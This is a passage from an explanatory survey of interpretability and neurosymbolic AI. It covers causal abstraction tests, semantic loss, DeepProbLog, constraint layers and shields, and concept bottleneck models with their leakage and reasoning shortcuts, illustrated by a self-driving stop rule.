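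The networks in these experiments were tiny, and nobody has shown how the number of explanations changes in a large transformer. Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. For some purposes, it may be enough to compare models without settling on an explanation of either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first finding it, and demonstrates the algorithm on toy models and pretrained language models.

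### When the mapping does the work

Researchers often test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose they think a driving network first computes "red light" and "pedestrian" and then combines them with "or". They run it on an empty road and replace the activations that supposedly represent "red light" with those from an image of a red light. If the proposal is right, the network should now output "stop". The share of such swaps that have the predicted effect is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If all of them do, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

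The activations that represent "red light" are hard to find because the information may be spread over many units. Researchers train an *alignment map*, which converts the activations into new variables, one of which should correspond to "red light". After the swap, the map converts them back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

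Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test loses its meaning without this limit, because some map perfectly aligns any network that solves a task with any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes a few further assumptions, chiefly that every hidden layer preserves all the information about the input and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. The first assumption helps explain the result. If the activations still identify the image, a sufficiently complicated map can do the computation that researchers meant to find in the network. It can compute whether there is a red light, then choose activations that make the network give the desired answer.

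Experiments showed that such maps can be learned even for networks that don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, and an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained language models with random weights. On a task about comparing pairs of inputs, the fit to a simpler network with random weights was over 80 per cent. The fit of one algorithm for that task stayed at about 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the map they used.

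The usual defence is to restrict the map to linear functions, and the same experiments give this some support. In a language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, so they could distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. The restriction is justified if networks store the relevant variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causally active variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks, and people who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

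Also, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting that is not guaranteed to work on new inputs. Testing a map on inputs unlike its training inputs is therefore a sensible extra check, though the results from random models show that ordinary held-out test data are not enough.

The objection applies less directly to decompilation, which derives the RASP program from the model's own weights without a flexible map. But training still sets the gates and constants during pruning and refits some of the MLPs, so a little of that flexibility remains.

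### What researchers can recover from large language models

Huang and colleagues did not try their method on large language models. They think it unlikely that a simple program could express everything such a model learns from varied text, including grammar and knowledge of the world. Their translation also assumes that a model encodes positions as GPT-2 does, which most newer models no longer do. But a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found *induction heads* in real language models, and these perform essentially the same steps as the program for copying a list.

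Most work on large models aims for circuits instead. Single neurons make poor building blocks because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the activations as a much longer list of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often has a recognisable subject, such as sport or a grammatical construction. In their 2025 work on circuit tracing, Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues used similar features to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's output. Such a graph doesn't provide a rule for other prompts, so it is even further from a program than a circuit that covers a whole prompt template.

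*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that produces one circuit for a whole task. It records activations for many inputs and predicts each later feature as a weighted sum of earlier ones. A penalty pushes weak connections to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit. The researchers used it on models with up to 9 billion parameters. On benchmark networks whose true circuits were known, it was about as accurate as leading methods that estimate the effect of interventions, but needed much less computation.

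The method takes little compute because it only observes activations and does not change them. Two features can rise and fall together because something else drives both, so a connection in the circuit need not mean that one feature affects the other. Yin and colleagues describe their linear model as a substitute for the real, non-linear computation and say it does not guarantee that the circuit behaves like the original model. The sparse autoencoder also loses some information when it re-expresses the activations, and that information cannot appear in the circuit.

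## Rules used in training and rules run at decision time

Engineers who already know the stopping rule can write it into the system instead of recovering it from a trained network. They can add it as a penalty used only during training to shape the weights, or as a step that runs for every decision.

### The rule as a penalty

Suppose a network gives three probabilities for a camera image: 0.7 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "stop". The engineers want its outputs to obey the rule "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian". If the three outputs are independent, four of the eight possible combinations obey the rule, with these probabilities:

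| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.084 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| No | No | No | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096 |

They add up to 0.552. A shorter calculation of the same total is 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.24, where 0.76 is the probability of a red light or a pedestrian. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines the *semantic loss* as the negative logarithm of this total, here −ln 0.552, or about 0.59. The loss is zero when the probability of obeying the rule is 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training multiplies the semantic loss by a chosen weight and adds the result to the ordinary error.

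The penalty needs no labels, so a network can also learn from unlabelled images. With only 100 labelled digits and the rule "exactly one class is correct", Xu and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent.

But a network can reduce the loss in unhelpful ways. In the example, the loss falls to about 0.35 if "stop" rises from 0.6 to 0.9. It also falls, though only to 0.56, if "pedestrian" rises from 0.2 to 0.5, whether or not anyone is crossing. A network that outputs 0 for all three on every image has no semantic loss, even when the light is red, so the ordinary error has to prevent this. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a digit classifier satisfied a rule about rotated images 100 per cent of the time but had 0 per cent accuracy on the digit the rule should have helped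 it learn.

Logic Tensor Networks, introduced in a 2016 paper of the same name, also turn rules into a training target. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. *logLTN* (2023) gives a typical set of operators: "not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is xy, and "x or y" is x + y − xy. With these operators, "red light or pedestrian" has a truth value of 0.76, the same as its probability.

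The two methods differ on the full rule. One can write it as a pair of conditions, "if stop, then red light or pedestrian" and "if red light or pedestrian, then stop". Reading "if x, then y" as "not x, or y" gives truth values of 0.856 and 0.696, with a product of about 0.60. One can also write it as "either the car stops and there is a red light or a pedestrian, or it doesn't stop and there is neither", which gives about 0.51. The two wordings are logically equivalent, so the semantic loss is the same for both. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a fuzzy penalty on their digit classifier. One wording of "exactly one class" had a constant truth value of 1, so the network could learn nothing from it, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), a later and fuller account of the method, accordingly lists the choice of operators among the settings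 that the loss depends on.

Rules about all images need one more operator, "for all". *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula for it, which is 1 minus a generalised average of how far the rule falls short on each example. The user sets the average's exponent, p, and higher values make the formula stricter. With p = 2, a rule that is completely false for one image in 1,000 and completely true for the rest still has a truth value of 0.968.

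### A low loss and the next image

For a single image, a semantic loss below 0.13 guarantees that the rounded outputs obey the rule. Engineers usually round each output to yes or no at 0.5, so each rounded value has a probability of at least 1/2, and the combination of all three has a probability of at least 1/8. If that combination broke the rule, the probability of obeying the rule would be at most 7/8, and the loss would be at least 0.13.

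Above that value, the loss does not determine whether the rounded outputs obey the rule. The image with outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 rounds to "red light, no pedestrian, stop", which obeys the rule. An image with outputs of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.6 has almost the same loss, 0.62, but rounds to "no red light, no pedestrian, stop", which breaks it.

The penalty applies only during training, which changes the weights until the loss is low on the training images. On the road, the network calculates "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop" from the pixels of each new image. The three may well agree when the image is similar to the training data, but no step in the calculation compares them or forces them to agree.

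The penalty also competes with the rest of the training objective. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), networks learn to imitate a demonstrated movement while satisfying a rule that the movement breaks. The two losses therefore cannot both reach zero, and slight violations can remain after training. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, object on principle to putting physical laws into the learned part of a model, because a law holds whatever the data, but how well a model follows a law it has to learn depends on the sample size.

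### Running the rule with DeepProbLog

DeepProbLog, a system that joins neural networks to a probabilistic version of the programming language Prolog, keeps the rule in the finished model. The network outputs probabilities only for "red light" and "pedestrian". A two-line program says "stop if red light" and "stop if pedestrian", and the system calculates the probability that at least one line applies. If the two probabilities are independent and equal 0.7 and 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. The network has no "stop" output that could contradict this result.

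During training, the system passes the error back through the same calculation. If the correct answer was "stop", a small increase in "red light" raises the result by 0.8 times that increase, because a red light changes the result only when there is no pedestrian. For "pedestrian" the factor is 0.3. The network can therefore learn both concepts from examples labelled only "stop" or "drive on", although these labels may not be enough for it to learn the concepts' intended meanings.

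The figure of 0.76 assumes that red lights and pedestrians occur independently. The chance of seeing at least one of them would be 0.7 if pedestrians appeared only at red lights, and 0.9 if they never appeared at red lights. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice, and that other hybrids represent how symbols vary together.

Running a rule does not always improve accuracy. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compared a reimplementation of DeepProbLog with a network that predicted the final answer directly. DeepProbLog did better with small networks and moderately restrictive rules. With deeper networks, or with rules that were very weak or very strict, the two performed about equally well.

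### Constraint layers and shields

A *constraint layer* comes after a network's last layer and changes outputs that break a rule. The layer in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the probability of each combination by 1 if it obeys the rule and by 0 if it doesn't, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For the car, that total is again 0.552. The probability of "no red light, no pedestrian, drive on" rises from 0.096 to 0.17 (0.096 ÷ 0.552), and that of the three combinations with "stop" rises to 0.83 in total. This differs from DeepProbLog's 0.76 because the layer also counts the network's own estimate for "stop". The semantic loss uses the same total only to adjust the weights, whereas this layer gives every forbidden combination a probability of exactly zero.

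Other layers correct the outputs without going through all the combinations. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that sets one variable at a time, in an order the user chooses. If earlier choices rule out the network's preferred value for a variable, the layer takes the most probable value still allowed. Suppose the outputs are 0.7 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "stop". If "stop" comes last, the layer has already set "red light" to "yes", so it changes the decision to "stop". If "stop" comes first, the layer sets the decision to "drive on" and then has to change "red light" to "no". This result also satisfies the rule, but the car runs a red light.

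Buleshnyi and colleagues use a solver that changes as few outputs as possible. Here that would result in a tie, since changing either "red light" or "stop" is enough to make the outputs agree, and a guarantee of agreement does not determine which one should change.

A *shield* applies a rule to actions, for example by blocking "drive on" whenever the network's "red light" or "pedestrian" output is above 0.5. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes shield layers that guarantee that the constraints hold for any input. Marra and colleagues add that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. If someone steps into the road and the network's "pedestrian" output is 0.2, the shield follows its rule and lets the car drive on.

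The system in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns when an action is forbidden while it learns the task by trial and error. It broke the rules more often early in training, when it was still unreliable at recognizing forbidden actions, but violations soon fell to nearly zero. Throughout training, it broke the rules less often than PPO-Lagrangian, which discourages violations with a penalty.

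### How often the outputs obey the rule

Ahmed and colleagues compared the two designs on three tasks. In one, a network had to find the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with missing edges. In another, it had to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi, given that person's ranking of six others. In the hardest, it had to find the easiest route across a 12 × 12 map from the computer game Warcraft II. An output was valid if it formed a real path or ranking, even if it was the wrong one.

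| Task | Valid, no rule | Valid, semantic loss | Valid, layer | Correct, semantic loss | Correct, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft route | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

Without a rule, the Warcraft network classified 97.7 per cent of individual map squares correctly, but 43 per cent of its routes were invalid. One wrong square can make a route invalid, and the ordinary error is calculated for each square separately.

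Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 18 tasks with the same layer in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. Five of these tasks show how much the results vary. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both missed and false labels.

| Task | Valid, no rule | Valid, semantic loss | Valid, layer | F1, semantic loss | F1, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes and manoeuvres (BDD-OIA) | 90% | 92% | 100% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
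| Road users in driving videos (ROAD-R) | 65% | 81% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Sushi ranking | 6% | 88% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 63% | 70% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The penalty worked well for sushi but left more than three-quarters of the sudoku outputs invalid. Bortolotti and colleagues kept its weight at 1 throughout, so a tuned penalty might have done better. The layer complies perfectly by design, but the penalised network had the higher F1 for sudoku and CIFAR-100.

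A layer also enforces mistakes in the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues asked language models to write the rules from plain-language descriptions. Given a brief description of the ROAD-R rules, a small model wrote a faulty formula. The layer enforced it, and every test prediction broke the real rules. In another task, a formula that allowed only 2 per cent of the valid combinations lowered F1 by 0.11 with the layer and by 0.05 with the penalty. The layer gives a wrongly excluded combination a probability of zero whatever the image shows, while a penalised network can still learn it from the labels.

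Some networks learn to follow a rule without being given it. Buleshnyi and colleagues generated artificial tasks with random logical rules and trained a network only on examples that followed them. The network predicts its outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. On the tasks where an ordinary network broke the rule in 10.5 per cent of cases, this network broke it in 1.1 per cent, and on the tasks with the strictest rules it never did. It was also more accurate than an ordinary network whose outputs a solver had repaired. The rule is then implicit logic in the full sense. Nothing guarantees that the network will keep following it, so Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver here as well.

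Whether near-perfect compliance is enough depends on how serious a violation would be. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checks in constraint reasoning, limits its case to problems where the constraints are explicit, checking takes few resources and violations have serious consequences. It also recommends that benchmark designers record whether each output was verified, came from a symbolic fallback or went unchecked, which a single compliance figure does not show.

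### The cost of an exact answer

Semantic loss, DeepProbLog and the layer of Ahmed and colleagues all depend on a *weighted model count*, the total probability of the combinations that make a formula true. The car's rule involves only eight combinations, but 30 yes-or-no outputs have about a billion. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, so probably no fast method works for every rule.

Engineers therefore compile the rule in advance into a circuit that replaces each "and" with a multiplication and each "or" with an addition. The circuit gives the right probability only if the two sides of an "or" can never both be true and the two sides of an "and" share no variables. "Red light or pedestrian" fails the first condition because a scene can contain both, so 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 counts those scenes twice. The compiler has to rewrite the rule as "red light, or no red light and a pedestrian",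 which gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

Once the circuit exists, each calculation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Some rules compile into small circuits. Xu and colleagues note that the work for "exactly one of n classes" can grow in proportion to n, while the direct formula needs about n² steps. For other rules, the compiler has to separate more and more cases, and the circuit becomes exponentially large. The circuit for the 12 × 12 Warcraft map had a size of about 10 billion.

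On 30 × 30 maps, Konathala and colleagues found that exact methods ran out of time and approximate ones produced valid routes in less than 7 per cent of cases. CASPER's routes were always valid. On sudoku, 66 per cent of CASPER's boards were correct, compared with 25 per cent for the strongest scalable baseline. CASPER scales because it never calculates the total probability of the valid combinations. It still has to compile the rule beforehand by searching for sets of conflicting conditions, and the number of these sets can also grow exponentially.

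An exact count is not always necessary. Marra and colleagues describe algorithms that tighten certified lower and upper bounds and can stop at any time. If the car stops whenever the probability is above 0.5, the red light alone gives a lower bound of 0.7, so the decision no longer depends on whether there is a pedestrian. If the rules are applied as a penalty, the car does no counting on the road, because the network needs the circuit only during training.

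### What stays in the weights

| Design | Explicit when the car decides | Implicit in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks | No rule | How the image leads to the concepts and to "stop", and whatever keeps them in agreement |
| DeepProbLog | The whole step from concepts to "stop" | How the image leads to 0.7 and 0.2 |
| Constraint layer | Which combinations are possible | How the image leads to the probabilities, and so which possible combination comes out on top |
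| Shield | Which actions the rule forbids in the scene as perceived | How the system perceives the scene and chooses among the permitted actions |

Samadi and Schuppert distinguish the outputs a model's logic allows from those its learned part rates as plausible. In the sushi task, the network has 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each pairing of a sushi type with a rank. These make 65,536 combinations, of which only 24 are rankings. The rule defines what a ranking is and so excludes the other combinations, but it doesn't determine which of the 24 a particular person would choose, which is what the model has to predict. By contrast, DeepProbLog's two lines for the car fully determine the decision once the concepts have their values.

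### Explaining the rule first, then the network

A rule that runs at decision time can also shorten the explanation of a decision. In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) first find a minimal set of concept values that is sufficient for the rule's output. They then look for sufficient sets of pixels only for the concepts in that set.

In one example, a network reads each digit of two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, separately, and a rule determines whether the first number is greater. The two leading digits are enough to show that it isn't, since a number that starts with 0 cannot be greater than one of the same length that starts with 1. The method therefore ignores the other four digits and uses a verifier to find which pixels of the two leading digits guarantee that the network reads them as 0 and 1.

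Paul and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of binary numbers, patterns in strings of digits, and a puzzle based on Pac-Man. In the puzzle, a network classifies each of 25 squares as empty, ghost, player or flag, and a program calculates the length of the shortest safe path. They compared the method with SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution.

| Explanation of a Pac-Man result | Squares involved | Pixels in the explanation | Average time |
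|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then verifier | 18% | 16% | 8 min |
| Rule first, then SHAP | 18% | 17% | 1 s |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid | 100% | 5% | 20 h 45 min |
| SHAP on a purely neural model | 100% | 70% | 5 min |

On average, the rule-first method had to explain only four or five of the 25 squares. SHAP took about a second on those squares, but most of a day on the whole hybrid. The verifier took longer but guaranteed that the selected pixels were a sufficient reason for the result. Paul and colleagues could not get this guarantee for the purely neural model because the network was too large to verify in a reasonable time.

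Explanation size alone is a poor measure here. Applying SHAP to the whole hybrid produced the smallest explanations, but their pixels were scattered over every square, and Paul and colleagues found that the explanations made no sense. The comparison with the purely neural model is also confounded by model size, since that model was far larger than the network that classifies one square at a time.

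The method assumes that each concept comes from a separate input, but in the driving example both concepts come from the same image. If the car stops for a red light with no pedestrian in view, the rule still narrows the explanation down to "red light", and pixels that guarantee "red light" also guarantee the stop. But that set of pixels may no longer be minimal, because fewer pixels might be enough to guarantee that at least one of the two concepts is present.

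## Named concepts between the network and the rules

A system like DeepProbLog runs its rule exactly, but it may learn "red light" and "pedestrian" from examples labelled only "stop" or "drive on". A more direct way to give the concepts their intended meanings is to train the network on labelled concepts as well, as in a *concept bottleneck model*. One part of this model turns the input into a value for each named concept, and another part computes the decision from those values alone. The second part is often a small network or a single layer of weights learned from data, which replaces the written rule.

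### Training a bottleneck and correcting it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for deep networks and compared three ways of training it:

- In *independent* training, the two parts learn separately. The decision part learns from the true concepts, although in use it receives the network's predictions.
- In *sequential* training, the concept network learns first, and the decision part then learns from its predictions.
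- In *joint* training, both parts learn at once by reducing a weighted sum of the concept error and the decision error. The decision error can therefore change what the concept values represent.

One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

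| Model | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (read out after training) |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points, with joint training closest to the ordinary network. The bird concepts were easier to predict than they would be in the field, because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes.

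The main attraction of a bottleneck is that a person can correct it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value and the model will update its grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with true ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error on x-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate because its decision part was trained on true values. It was slightly less accurate than the other two without corrections. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off for joint training, which raises initial accuracy but makes corrections less effective.

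Correcting the predicted concepts also tests whether the decision part uses them as their names suggest. If it uses the "bone spur" value as a measure of bone spurs, replacing the predicted value with the true one should make its grades more accurate. Koh and colleagues trained the concept and decision parts of one x-ray model jointly, with a weight of only 0.01 on the concept error, and inserting the true concepts made its grades slightly less accurate. The decision part evidently relied on information in the predicted values that the true ones did not contain.

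### What a value of 0.63 can carry

Researchers call this *concept leakage*. Suppose a learned decision part controls how hard a car brakes. The car's network outputs 0.93 for a red light on a dry road and 0.63 for a red light on ice. Both values count as a correct "yes" because they are above 0.5, but the decision part can learn to brake gently when the value is between 0.5 and 0.75. The car then responds to ice, which is not on its list of concepts. If a person changes the 0.63 to 1 to correct it, because the light is certainly red, the car brakes hard on the ice.

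A fixed rule does not prevent leakage either. Suppose the car stops whenever the probability of a red light or a pedestrian is above 0.5, but the training labels also require it to stop for cyclists. For a lone cyclist, the network can output 0.4 for "red light" and 0.4 for "pedestrian". Both correctly round to "no", but the combined probability under the rule is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops. Someone who reads only the rounded concepts will see no reason for the stop.

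Joint training rewards this behaviour because any extra information that improves the decision lowers the total error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested models with one concept each. The jointly trained model carried information about the target beyond that concept. The independent and sequential models showed no such advantage, performing about as well as a model given the concept's true value.

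### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy does not detect the problem, because 0.63 and 0.93 both round to 1 and count as equally correct. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the *mutual information* between each concept value and the decision, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It then subtracts the mutual information between the true concept and the decision.

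For example, suppose red lights and pedestrians each appear in half of all scenes, independently of each other. The car should stop in three-quarters of scenes, and the uncertainty about its decision is 0.81 bits. The decision is certain when there is a red light and has one bit of uncertainty when there isn't, because the car is then equally likely to stop or go. Knowing whether there is a red light therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits, so the true concept removes 0.31 of the 0.81 bits, or 38 per cent. If the network's value for "red light" removed 60 per cent, its *concepts-task leakage* would be 0.60 minus 0.38, or 0.22. A companion score, *interconcept leakage*, makes the same kind of comparison for how much pairs of concepts reveal about each other.

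Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked equally good. In one pair, built for images of simple shapes, both models had 100 per cent concept accuracy and almost the same task scores. When the researchers inserted the true concepts, one model did as well as a decision part trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Their training differed only in the weight on the concept error, which was 0.1 for the sound model and 0.01 for the leaky one. In another pair, with equal weights, a model that passed on unbounded scores instead of probabilities fell 30 percentage points short. The leakage scores distinguished the leaky model in each pair, and they stayed close to zero for models that use only yes-or-no concepts.

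Parisini and colleagues also found that a bad response to true concepts in the correction test shows that a model leaks, but that a model can respond well and still leak. *Concept embedding models*, for example, replace each concept's number with a vector, which is a mix of a "present" vector and an "absent" vector weighted by the concept's probability. A correction selects one of the two vectors. But the network computes both from the image, so either one can still carry unnamed information to the decision.

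*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four designs, from a single training run of each:

| Design | Leakage about the task | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM, which also uses vectors | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM, in the last row, has a leakage score near zero partly because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

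There is no standard measure of leakage yet. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose one based on information theory. They tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts from least to most relevant and checks whether their learned values predict the label better than their true values. Its example is a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male".

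### Closing the leak or using it

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the decision. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such hard concepts as an improvised limit on information. Rounding removes the leak, but in the cyclist example it also turns 0.4 and 0.4 into two zeros, so the car no longer stops when it should. A milder method draws each concept's yes-or-no value at random according to its probability and averages the resulting decisions. It would not help here, because 64 per cent of the draws would contain at least one "yes" and the average would still be 0.64.

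Training can also penalise a concept's representation for carrying any information beyond the concept itself. Even a perfect penalty cannot add a concept missing from the list, so the model's accuracy is still limited by the concepts its designers named.

That limit can be severe. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) used only 22 of the 112 bird attributes and compared an independently trained bottleneck with a model that had 500 extra, unnamed units alongside its concepts. The bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly and the model with extra units 73.3 per cent, although both predicted the concepts with about equal accuracy.

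Models with so many unnamed units usually ignore corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by also penalizing the model during training for wrong decisions made after the true concepts were inserted. The decision part then has to use the named concepts as far as it can and the unnamed units only for the rest. With this penalty, the model's accuracy rose as a person corrected more concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it supplies information missing from the concept list and leaves each concept's own information where a correction can change it.

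To check whether the model used its concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with those of the ordinary bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two ordinary bottlenecks with different random starts. This suggests that the model uses the named concepts sensibly, but 500 smaller weights can have a large combined effect. After several corrections, the model was more accurate than the ordinary bottleneck given all 22 true concepts, so part of its decision must come from the unnamed units.

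Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than one of an inaccurate model. The first claim seems hasty, because a reader can trace every answer from a bottleneck without leakage to the 22 concepts, even though it will often misidentify the bird. This isn't possible for the model with unnamed units.

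Which model is better depends on the use. Parisini and colleagues describe a system that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the listed concepts describes this, so the network may encode a prediction of spread in "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade may then unknowingly erase that prediction. Storing it in separate unnamed units would prevent this, but the doctor still could not see or question it.

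Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, separate the inputs instead. A selector sends each image either to a model that applies logical rules to concepts or to a remainder network without named concepts. They repeat the process on the remainder, adding rule-based models until these cover at least 90 per cent of the images or the remainder becomes too inaccurate. Bird images required six rule-based models. A user can tell which decisions have a rule, but the concepts in those rules may still leak and the selectors are neural networks.

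A longer list of concepts would also help, but labelling is expensive. *Label-free* bottlenecks avoid hand labelling by using pretrained language and vision models to propose concepts and detect them in images. Marra and colleagues warn that such a bottleneck can inherit the pretrained models' errors. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concept lists are incomplete too.

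### Right decisions from wrong concepts

Leakage can occur even when every concept is correct after rounding. In a reasoning shortcut, the concepts themselves are wrong, as with the car that mistook pedestrians for red lights. Shortcuts arise mainly when the training data has labels only for the final decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains how to count them.

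With two yes-or-no concepts, there are four kinds of scene: neither, red light only, pedestrian only, and both. A network could label each kind as any of the four, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible labellings. To get every decision right, it must label "neither" correctly, because the car drives on only in that case. It can label each of the other three kinds as any of those three, because the car stops in all of them. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 labellings, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

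More data of the same type will not narrow down the 27 relabellings, since all of them give the correct decision in every scene. If M concept combinations lead to the same decision, they multiply the number of relabellings by M to the power of M. Adding "cyclist" as a third reason to stop gives seven stop states and 823,543 relabellings.

The count assumes that all four kinds of scene occur in training. If no training scene contained both a red light and a pedestrian, the network could label that combination as anything, and 36 relabellings would fit the data. In nine of them, the first time the car encountered both, the network would label the scene "neither" and the car would drive on.

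Suppose engineers also label the same scenes with the correct decision for an emergency vehicle, which stops only for pedestrians. A red light alone is now the only kind of scene in which the car stops and the emergency vehicle drives on, so the network has to classify it correctly. Both vehicles still have to stop in "pedestrian only" and "both" scenes, so the network can classify each of these as either. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 relabellings, 3 of which are shortcuts. All three get the pedestrian right and are wrong only about whether there is also a red light.

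A rule can be so permissive that a network can satisfy it while almost ignoring its input. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images of handwritten digits, in which the only information given is that the first digit plus the second equals the third. The network can satisfy this rule perfectly by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0, without learning to read any digits.

In the more common version of the task, the network is given images of two digits and learns from their sum. If it reads each image separately and the training data include every pair, it has no shortcut. For example, two sevens add up to 14, and only 7 gives 14 when doubled, so the network cannot consistently read a seven as anything else. But a network that processes both images at once could swap the digits without changing the sum.

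### Label accuracy against concept accuracy

A shortcut shows up as a gap between the accuracy of the decisions and the accuracy of the concepts. Suppose the four kinds of scene are equally common, and the network reports every scene with a red light, a pedestrian or both as "red light only". All its decisions are correct, but its "red light" is correct in only 75 per cent of scenes and its "pedestrian" in 50 per cent. The 50 per cent overstates the network's ability to recognise pedestrians, because it never detects one and is right only when there is none.

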